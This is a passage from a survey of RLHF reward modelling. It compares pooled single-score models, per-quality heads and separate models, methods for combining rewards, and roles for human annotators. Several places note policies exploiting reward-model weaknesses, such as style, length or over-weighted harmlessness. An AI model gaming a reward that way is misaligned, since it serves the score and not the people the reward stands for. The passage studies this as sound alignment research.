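Testing whether one score can capture both what people like and what is correct requires measuring the two separately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its preference half contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its correctness half contains 2,555 prompts from tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, each with 32 answers from the same model. A program checks every answer, and the reward model should score correct answers above incorrect ones.

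The two halves can diverge because a visitor may vote for a well-presented answer without checking it, while presentation doesn't affect the program's result. The separation is imperfect because Claude 3 Haiku, one of the four models that supplied answers, tended to write shorter code when it was right. A reward model could therefore score well on that part of the correctness half just by favouring shorter code.

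Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on the preference half predicted the final ranking better than accuracy on the correctness half, which is unsurprising because votes also decided the ranking. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for style, only the preference half lost predictive power, and it lost only a little.

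More important for pooling, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. The researchers suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. Nine models are too few to establish this firmly, but the result gives developers a reason to distrust a high average from a pooled model.

### WorldPM

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, is the largest published test of what a pooled reward model learns from more data. It uses about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Each comparison pairs two replies to the same post, and the reply with more net votes counts as preferred. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs for one pass, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They then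 measured the same loss on three groups of tests from outside the forums.

| Test group | What the tests contain | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, with checkable answers | No useful learning at 1.5B; at 7B, small gains on some tests and rising loss on harder ones; steady falls at 72B |
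| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4 judgments | Loss soon levelled off or rose, at every size |

The first two rows are impressive because a large model learned to detect mistakes from the votes of forum users, who were not labelling planted errors and most of whom never saw the test domains. The third row needs an explanation, and the researchers examined whether style could provide one.

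For each test pair, they took the reward margin $D$ and a list $Z$ of differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They then fitted a combined score

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

to the annotators' choices. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives a comparison without style control. Extra fitted weights can lower the loss even if the reward model has learned nothing new, so a gap between the two versions means little by itself. But on the Arena votes and GPT-4 judgments the gap widened as models and training data grew, while on HelpSteer2, whose makers controlled the annotation more tightly, style control made little difference. The larger WorldPM models were relying less on style, and therefore agreed less with judges who still rewarded it.

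Results from the forum's held-out pairs fit this account. Early in training, the model was right on 82 percent of pairs in which people preferred the longer reply, but on only 57 percent of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly while accuracy on the first held steady. The model learned a crude preference for length first and the exceptions later, which suggests that the near-constant weights in the earlier objection result partly from too little training. More training did not eliminate them entirely, since the model's choices still tracked length more closely than people's votes did.

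Style explains only part of the flat line. With style controlled, the 72B model generally beat the 7B model, but more training data still didn't help either. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open but suspect further conflicts between what forum users and other judges value. The choice of judge does matter. When WorldPM picked the best of 256 answers, its results on an automated benchmark with instructions to be concise kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On another, where the instruction is only to give the best output from a human perspective, the 72B model peaked at 0.6 million.

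Disagreement among the judges could also limit the gains. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a model that has learned the split perfectly gets the lowest possible average loss, about 0.67, which is only slightly better than the 0.69 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance.

### What the mathematics board taught

Before the main run, the researchers trained 7B models on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources, including one limited to StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives accuracy in percent. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgments, RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and RM-Bench tests for subtle errors.

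| Training data | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

Votes on mathematics predicted Arena visitors' preferences as well as votes on all topics did. Reddit covers far more of human life than a mathematics board, but its votes predicted those preferences barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic". StackExchange's boards share a voting system and a culture that rewards careful, complete answers, and that culture may be what transfers. None of the tests isolates political or moral disputes, where a taste for careful answers would give little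 guidance on which side to prefer.

WorldPM offers evidence both for and against pooling. Training with one loss on unsorted votes produced a model that recognises errors across domains, with no sign that mathematics and general conversation need separate treatment. But the gains from scale came mostly on questions with right or wrong answers, where developers increasingly have alternatives to reward models. The researchers note that rules now supply accurate rewards for mathematics and code, and that retrieval helps to check facts. They consider reward models indispensable for subjective questions, but training on 15 million pairs brought no steady improvement on those.

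WorldPM, which was trained on forum data, is a useful starting point even for subjective judgments, though it helps much less with them than with mathematics. When the 72B model was fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, starting from WorldPM instead of the ordinary language model raised style-controlled accuracy from 69.9 to 77.2 percent on PPE's mathematics problems and from 64.8 to 66.7 percent on its human votes.

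### Skywork-Reward-V2

The strongest results for a single score come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who paid more attention to the quality of their comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they gathered 40 million public comparisons from over 40 sources and kept 26 million. Annotators first checked a small part of the data with search engines, code execution and help from language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Finally, two reward models trained on the checked data filtered the rest. The eight resulting models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and use the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

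The table compares the two best with INF-ORM, the strongest earlier open model in the study. RM-Bench's normal setting pairs right and wrong answers that have similar style, while its hard setting gives the wrong answer the more attractive style.

| Model | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 64.2 | 64.4 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 77.3 | 83.4 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
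| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, 40M version | 79.8 | 87.2 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The 40M version adds discarded pairs with their labels reversed. An attractive style on the wrong answer lowers its score by about 3 points, against 26 for INF-ORM. Correctness and preference also rose together, so developers using a single score did not have to choose between them at this level of performance. The preference score suggests that WorldPM, whose best fine-tuned version scored only 68.9 percent, had not reached the limit set by human disagreement. Some caution is needed because public preference data includes other votes from Chatbot Arena, the source of PPE's preference half. Liu and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with benchmark prompts, but a model can still learn the habits of the site's visitors.

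On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with verifiable answers, the 40M version scored 79.9 percent on knowledge questions, against 67.5 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting. On coding it scored 85.7 against o3-mini's 100. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reports similar overall scores for the two, at 82 and 80.9 percent, and notes that the reward model uses one token per judgment while o3-mini needs at least thousands.

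Skywork's success is evidence only for pooling curated data. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on all the public datasets in their survey without curation, its average score was 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 they got from the best single dataset. They also used the labels that pooling supposedly avoids. In the first stage, language models rated pairs for objectivity and controversy, and annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial ones.

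No newer single-score model outperforms Skywork in the 2026 comparisons considered here. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), published in September, still uses Skywork's figures as a reference for resistance to style. *Skill-RM* (2026) describes an agent-style judge that averages 86.2 on three benchmarks, against 85.6 for the standard 8B Skywork model, but the 40M version's published scores on the same three average 88.6. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a combination of rubrics, an overall score and executable checks beats the standard Skywork model on RewardBench 2. Both systems improve on the standard model by adding evaluation procedures, which is some evidence against relying on a pooled score alone.

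### Contested questions go largely untested

Only 6.2 percent of Skywork's pairs were rated highly controversial, and annotators discarded pairs when they could not decide which answer was better. Discarding these pairs made the training signal cleaner but also removed many of the comparisons that would have required a pooled model to reconcile conflicting values. Liu and colleagues found, in early experiments they describe as under-studied, that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the model irrelevant cues such as text format. They acknowledge that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences and that their annotation rules may miss minority ones.

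Benchmarks have a similar gap, because a test of accuracy needs an answer key. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that standard benchmarks cover moral judgment only sparsely. When they tested five prominent reward models on safety, moral norms and ethical reasoning, INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score but did not come first on any of the three. Even these tests mostly have one answer marked as right. Checking that a model prefers keeping a promise to breaking it tests for a widely shared norm, and the result is little evidence of how the model would score essays on assisted dying.

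Leaving such essays out of the training data doesn't make a reward model neutral about them. The model still scores them based on what it learned from other comparisons, and the policy still learns to produce essays that score higher. A pooled model could consistently favour one side of the assisted dying debate with hardly any effect on its benchmark scores.

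## The case for a separate score for each quality

A pooled reward model gives an essay on assisted dying a single score, which could reflect the essay's accuracy, its warmth or the side it takes. A developer who suspects that the essay's side affected the score cannot tell from that number alone. Supporters of separate scores want the model to score each quality individually, which makes the trade-off between qualities a later step that people can examine and change.

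### What an overall choice hides

The annotator in the earlier example chose answer B, the warm essay, and her choice also tended to raise the reward for its wrong date. If she had judged accuracy and tone separately, the data would show that A is more accurate and B has the better tone. B could then get credit for its tone while its accuracy score fell.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *HelpSteer* that the preference datasets of the time did not specify what made one answer more helpful than another, so a model could learn to prefer long answers simply because they were long.

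Judge models write a critique of two answers before choosing one, but a correct choice reveals little about the reasons for it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares their critiques with those that people wrote about the same pairs. When the judge chose correctly, its critique was still flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example about the French Revolution, the judge praised the better answer for its structure and called both answers factually correct, while the human critic had marked the other answer down for historical errors. The percentages are approximate because a language model also matched the critiques. A convincing explanation for the flawed critiques is that, with only two options, a judge with bad reasons still picks the right one half the time. The same mismatch between result and reasoning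 almost never occurred on mathematics problems, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right number.

People also agree more when they answer narrower questions. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, the more complete answer is more helpful in the narrow sense and the refusal is safer, so each ranking is easy even though an overall choice is awkward. Workers agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement about overall quality therefore comes from people weighing the two qualities differently. Most of it remains after the split, since workers still disagreed on about a third of the narrower judgments.

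### Several heads on one network

The cheapest design keeps one network and gives it several outputs, which researchers call heads. HelpSteer supplied 37,000 samples for this purpose, with ratings for the five attributes that HelpSteer2 later reused, from helpfulness to verbosity. The network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $A$ into a list of numbers $h(x,A)$, and head $k$ takes a weighted sum of that list. Training minimises the squared distance between each head's output and the rating $s_k$ that annotators gave:

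$$\sum_k \big(v_k^\top h(x,A) - s_k\big)^2$$

This loss uses ratings instead of comparisons, so it doesn't involve the Bradley-Terry likelihood. One benefit is that a correctness rating of 4, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward of 4, is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. In the HelpSteer2 annotation guide, Wang and colleagues reserve a 4 for answers that contain no false information and omit no necessary detail.

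In that definition, the guide still combines correctness and completeness into one attribute, so an answer that gives the right dose of paracetamol but leaves out a warning loses points on the same scale as an answer that gives the wrong dose. A separate accuracy score is also only as reliable as the checking behind it, and annotators could tick a box to say that they had been unable to verify the key information.

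Several heads produce several numbers, and training a policy needs one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the prompt decide how to combine them. Their 8-billion-parameter model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads, which they trained on ratings from eight datasets. A small additional network called a gate reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

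$$R(x,A) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,A).$$

When a gate sets the weight of each score according to the prompt, the combined reward has the same form as the prompt-dependent reward that a pooled model can represent implicitly, but a developer can read the weights. If the gate puts little weight on correctness for a question about paracetamol, the developer can see the mistake before training any policy on the reward.

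Even when each quality has its own head, the heads can still measure some of the same things. Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing each multiple so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity over a reference dataset (the prime in $r'_k$ marks this correction). A corrected score can still depend on length for individual prompts, because a positive correlation on some prompts can cancel a negative one on others.

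ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the plain Bradley-Terry model whose network it uses. It gained most on difficult chat pairs and on reasoning, and lost a little on ordinary chat. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the design, because ArmoRM also learned from ratings and choices that the plain model had never seen. Its lead also did not last. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, measured ArmoRM at 55.8 percent on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50, while Skywork's pooled model of the same size reaches about 82 percent in another evaluation. About a year of improvements in data apparently mattered more than the number of heads.

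### Separate models, and merging them again

Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a separate reward model for each quality. Meta did this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), reasoning that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict and that one model would struggle with both. Each reward model did best on its own test set, but the gap was much larger for one than for the other.

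| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model judged safety nearly as well as the safety model did, probably because Meta had mixed safety comparisons and public datasets into its training data. The safety model's data included 10 percent helpfulness comparisons, which Meta found especially useful when both answers in a pair were safe. So even the best-known example of separate models pooled comparisons across domains and separated only the scores.

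Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, take separation further in a narrower field. With the help of legal experts, they divide the quality of Chinese legal answers into style, elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. They score candidate answers on each dimension with a rubric, turn the scores into comparisons, and train three Bradley-Terry models from the same starting network. To avoid running three models, they then merge them. If $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the starting network and $\theta_d$ those of the model for dimension $d$, the merged model is

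$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_d (\theta_d - \theta_0).$$

Adding the three sets of changes together gave mixed results, though it had seemed promising because the sets pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03. In the style test, each reward model picked the authentic text from a pair. On the other two dimensions, it chose among five candidate answers and was scored on the quality of its choices.

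| Reward model | Style | Elements | Reasoning chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that dimension | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged model | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| No reward model | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |

Merging barely lowered the score on elements, but it lowered the style score by 12 points and removed most of the specialist's advantage on reasoning. The third row raises doubts about the whole approach, because Skywork's general-purpose pooled model, which had no special training in Chinese law, came close to two of the specialists and beat the third. But the specialists needed far less training data, and their separate scores can show which part of a legal answer is weak.

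### Do separate labels give better results?

The cleanest tests change only the labels on the same answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model scored each answer overall and on individual aspects such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They built two sets of 60,908 comparisons, one from the overall score and one from the average of the aspect scores, and trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each with Direct Preference Optimization. The model trained on the averaged aspect scores did better, scoring 61.0 to 60.3 across 11 benchmarks. Reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following each improved by about two points, while factual knowledge, coding and safety each fell by less than one.

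In a looser comparison from the same study, HelpSteer, with 9,270 comparisons built from ratings of separate attributes, produced about the same average score as HH-RLHF, with 158,530 overall choices. Those datasets differ in many other ways, so the UltraFeedback result is better evidence. But Ivison and colleagues averaged the aspect ratings into one label before training, so their experiment supports asking about qualities separately and doesn't show whether the reward model should also score them separately.

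In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA examined that second question using human labels. They collected overall preferences from annotators who had also rated the same answers on the five attributes. They then trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on the different labels and scored each version on RewardBench.

| Labels used for training | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
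|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Overall preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then overall preferences | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The first three rows are too close to separate with confidence. Five heads did slightly better than a single head on difficult chat and slightly worse overall. The researchers preferred the single head because it avoids conflicts between attributes and needs no weighted sum. They also found that ratings on a five-point scale lose distinctions that a direct comparison records. In 45.5 percent of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

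RewardBench only tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, so it cannot measure the benefit of being able to see or change a trade-off. Dai and colleagues' experiment comes closer because they used the labels to train policies. The policy trained on a single overall preference became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than that of the policy trained with separate labels. If separate scores rarely make a reward model more accurate, the case for them is that they give developers control over such trade-offs, and how good that control is depends on how developers combine the scores.

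### Sums, switches and limits

Most developers use a weighted sum, $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, which is simple and lets any quality make up for any other at a fixed rate. With equal weights, gaining a point of polish offsets losing a point of accuracy, however inaccurate the answer already is. ArmoRM's gate changes the rate from prompt to prompt, but within a prompt its score is still a weighted sum.

Meta scored safety and helpfulness separately and used one score at a time as the reward. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe answers or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Helpfulness therefore could not make up for a safety score below the threshold. However, a rule like this is only as reliable as the score that triggers it. In Meta's test set, the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe answers, and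 11 percent of the answers it flagged were safe.

Dai and colleagues treat safety as a limit. Their policy maximises a helpfulness reward $R$ while a separate cost model $C$, which scores harm, has to stay below a ceiling. A ceiling needs a meaningful zero, and a Bradley-Terry score lacks one. So they also asked crowdworkers to label each answer as safe or unsafe, and added a term to the cost model's loss that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Training then solves

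$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)\Big],$$

where the constant $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. In practice the algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy using the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare. The weight on safety therefore follows the policy's behaviour instead of staying where a developer first put it.

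In the experiments, seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance than a weight that moved during training. Extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate ones fell short on both. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was weak and had little safety training, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

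The limit applies to the average across answers, because enforcing it on every possible answer is impractical. Very safe answers can therefore offset a few dangerous ones. If someone adapted the method to accuracy, a policy could meet its target and still occasionally recommend eight grams of paracetamol.

### A sum that asks for every quality at once

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead aim for a policy whose answers are good in every respect. They call an answer good on quality $i$ if people would prefer it on that quality to an acceptable reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward for that quality and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's.

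If judgments of the different qualities are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the probability that an answer is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Since the best policy under the usual objective depends on the exponential of the reward, it favours answers according to their chance of being good if the reward is the logarithm of that chance. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

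$$u(x,A) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,A) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Each term is close to zero for an answer well above the reference and falls roughly linearly as the answer gets worse than the reference. An excellent score on one quality can therefore raise the total only slightly, while there is no limit to how much a poor score can lower it.

Three answers to the paracetamol question show the effect. The accuracy and polish scores below are relative to the reference answer, so zero means as good as the reference.

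| Answer | Accuracy | Polish | Plain sum | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight grams, beautifully presented | −2 | 5 | 3 | −2.13 |
| Four grams, ordinary presentation | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.82 |
| Four grams with full detail, badly presented | 5 | −3 | 2 | −3.06 |

Under the plain sum, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy would give the dangerous answer 2.7 times as often as the ordinary correct one. Under the transformed sum, it would give the correct answer 3.7 times as often as the dangerous one. A developer could also reverse the first result by giving accuracy a weight above 1.25, but an even more polished dangerous answer would still win. With the transformation, no amount of polish can make the dangerous eight-gram answer win, because its low accuracy alone keeps its total at or below −2.13.

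In the third row, a thorough and correct answer in a terrible format scores below the polished wrong one, because the transformation treats the qualities alike. A developer can fix this by lowering the reference value for polish. Lowering it by three points raises the third answer to −0.70 and leaves the wrong one at −2.13. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that reference values act as weights in this way, but someone still has to decide how much polish is enough.

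They trained small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed sum did better at every strength of the penalty, and by the widest margin when the policy had moved far from the reference model. They counted an answer as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, which is close to the goal they had built into the reward. But the method also reduced habits that the reward models scored highly without good reason, such as formatting everything as a list and telling users to consult a professional. Because the gain from a high score levels off, the policy earns less by exaggerating a feature that already scores well.

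### Scores on different scales

A sum of scores also depends on their units. LexReward's style reward, for example, combines five measures of how far an answer departs from the language of real court judgments. On a calibration set of real judgments, the typical departure is about 26 for sentence length and about 0.012 for the frequency of conjunctions. Conjunctions would hardly count in a raw sum, so Cai and colleagues divide each measure by its typical size before averaging.

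The same problem arises in policy training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and adds up the rewards for each. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a result above zero more likely. Dividing the total rescales it but leaves the balance between its parts unchanged. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then rescales the sum across the whole training batch.

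Suppose a group has four answers, with accuracy scored 0 or 1 and polish scored from 0 to 20.

| Answer | Accuracy | Polish | Raw sum | Sum after normalising each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.30 |
| Correct, tidy | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.48 |
| Wrong, elegant | 0 | 12 | 12 | −0.48 |
| Wrong, very elegant | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0.30 |

The raw sum puts both wrong answers above the group's average of 10.5, so training makes them more likely. Normalising the scores moves the tidy correct answer to the top, but the most elegant wrong answer stays above zero because the two qualities now have equal influence. For a question about dosage, accuracy should matter more. Doubling its weight after normalisation puts both correct answers above both wrong ones, whereas doubling it before would have left the order unchanged.

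Liu and colleagues had a further reason to normalise each reward before combining them. Suppose two answers are compared on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both tests. GRPO gives the other answer the same signal whether it passes one test or both, while their method gives it twice the signal for passing both. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 29.4 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 23.1 percent under GRPO, and kept more of its answers within a length limit.

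Most of their rewards come from simple checks with a few possible values. A learned reward can take any value, so normalising it can exaggerate trivial differences. After normalisation, two answers with politeness scores of 4.00 and 4.01 are as far apart as two answers that score 0 and 1.

Their experiments also show that the size of a weight may not predict its effect. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for a correct solution and another for keeping within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model broke the limit, because the length reward was so much easier to earn. The model broke the limit clearly more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct solutions worked better. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2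 to 12.3 percent, and changes in the weight then had a steady, predictable effect. The equivalent for paracetamol would be to give no credit for polish unless the dose is right, which requires a dependable way to check the dose.

### Who sets the weights

Every rule so far requires someone to choose a weight, a threshold, a ceiling or a reference value. Defenders of pooling would rather leave that choice to annotators, who judge whole answers in context.

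Supporters of separate scores reply that pooling also sets weights, through the mix of the data. Bai and colleagues tested this by training reward models on the same total number of comparisons while varying the share about helpfulness, rather than harmlessness, from none to all in steps of 10 percent. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other, which means they had learned to prefer the wrong answers. The mix therefore determined which quality a model favoured. According to Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, Bai's team found that their policy was exploiting the harmlessness part of the pooled reward, and responded by raising the proportion of helpfulness data. Changing the proportion was a choice of weights, though few people outside the team would recognise it as one.

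The reply is somewhat weaker for larger models. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in their smallest model but only 1.5 percent in the largest. They suggest that a large model identifies the kind of conversation and applies the matching standard, so the proportions matter less. This works when the prompt shows which standard applies, as a request for help with a crime does. But when one answer is more accurate and the other has a better tone, the prompt doesn't show which quality the annotator cared about, so the share of annotators who favored each still determines the outcome, whatever the model's size.

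Learned weights can still depend on comparisons that mix qualities together. ArmoRM's heads were trained on ratings, but the gate that weights them was trained on overall choices from ten preference datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss. If the annotators who made those choices overvalued polish, the gate will give it too much weight. But a developer can inspect and override the gate's weights, which isn't possible with a single pooled score. Qian and colleagues let the weights change during training, raising each one while its reward is below a target and lowering it once the target is reached. This saves manual tuning, but people still choose the targets and the range within which each weight can move.

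So separate scores are not the only approach that requires a choice of weights. They do let a developer change the weights without collecting new comparisons, and they let outsiders criticise the weights if the developer publishes them. But they lose some of the annotators' sense of context, unless a gate recovers it from overall choices.

Separate scores help least with the part of the assisted dying essays that people argue about, which is the side each essay takes. Accuracy and tone can each have a head, so a warm style no longer masks the wrong date for the Dutch law. But a head for the side taken would need a scale that ranks one side above the other. A developer could score balance instead, which many readers would accept for a public chatbot, but a reader who thinks one side is plainly right will not agree that balance is a virtue here. Each head also still averages its annotators'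 judgments. If half think an essay is fair and half think it is slanted, the fairness head learns a middling score, just as a pooled model would.

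## The case for a different procedure for each kind of question

Suppose half the annotators find an essay on assisted dying fair and half find it slanted. A developer who wants a better fairness score could replace them with experts in medical ethics, people trained in company policy, or a random sample of the public. She can't settle the choice by collecting more data, because it depends on why annotators' judgments should count at all. Some researchers think the reasons differ between facts, taste and politics, and that separate scores are therefore not enough.

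### Three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three different jobs that annotators can do. He calls the simplest one extension. In this model, developers know what they want but cannot judge every case themselves, so annotators try to choose as the developers would. A developer who thinks an annotator chose wrongly has no reason to accept the choice.

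In the second role, annotators supply evidence. They may know whether an answer is true, or their judgments may show what a community believes or prefers. Developers who disagree with them therefore have a reason to reconsider.

The third role is authority, where annotators' choices give developers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not anyone thinks the choices are correct. Coyne accepts that a lone crowdworker has no such authority, but argues that a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. The group then works as a "mini-legislature" and can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the right answer.

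A pharmacist's vote on the dose of paracetamol counts because she is probably right, so an equally well-informed colleague could vote in her place. A member of the public would have a vote on assisted dying because she is one of the people the decision affects, and a better-informed person could not replace her.

One objection is that annotators cannot have authority over a company that hires them and designs their task. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then submit to their decisions. The comparison holds only if something makes it hard for the company to ignore the annotators' judgments. A government usually has to change a law to overrule such an agency, while a company can retrain its model without telling anyone.

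### What each role requires

These roles call for different people, instructions, checks and voting rules. The table summarises Coyne's recommendations. It puts evidence about facts and evidence about a community on separate rows.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the developers' own labels | Usually keep the majority's choice |
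| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between annotators | Usually keep the majority's choice |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Expect disagreement, so don't use it as a test | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Expect disagreement, so don't use it as a test | Use a fair rule, with majority rule as a starting point |

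The last column connects this framework to the Bradley-Terry likelihood. A margin fitted to every vote reflects how annotators split. A developer wants that information for questions about community standards, but not for factual questions such as the correct dose of paracetamol. A developer who pools both kinds of comparison and processes all the votes the same way will therefore mishandle one kind.

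Agreement is a weak check on facts, though, because annotators can all share the same false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Test questions with documented answers would catch that mistake. Coyne treats such "gold" labels as a sign of extension because he has in mind labels that express the developers' own judgment, but a label copied from an atlas doesn't express their judgment.

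### Mixtures that defeat themselves

Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined. If a company recruits a sample of the public and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff, the remaining annotators no longer represent the public. He thinks extension and evidence usually conflict too, because an annotator cannot aim at both the developers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. The two aims coincide, however, if developers want annotators to track the truth or the community's standards. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because their members are chosen at random.

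Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. But they also tested applicants on recognising sensitive speech and asked them how well they could identify it for different groups. Coyne sees this as a search for independent evidence, in tension with the rest of the design.

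This criticism is not entirely convincing, because his own exception could cover the case. If OpenAI's researchers wanted the model to avoid speech that various groups find offensive, recruiting people who could recognise such speech served the researchers' preferences. His criticism of the instructions is more convincing. They told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which an annotator could read as a request to apply OpenAI's standards, her own or the community's. If annotators read it differently, the reward model learns from answers to different questions, and some of their apparent disagreement is confusion about the task.

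Coyne's main example of treating workers' judgments as evidence is Anthropic's project, which produced the HH-RLHF dataset. Bai and colleagues kept the instructions loose, did not select workers for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. They also discussed hard cases with workers on Slack. Coyne objects that these discussions diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own, though he grants that they may have been necessary in practice. The jury theorems support his objection, since shared advice leads workers to make the same errors.

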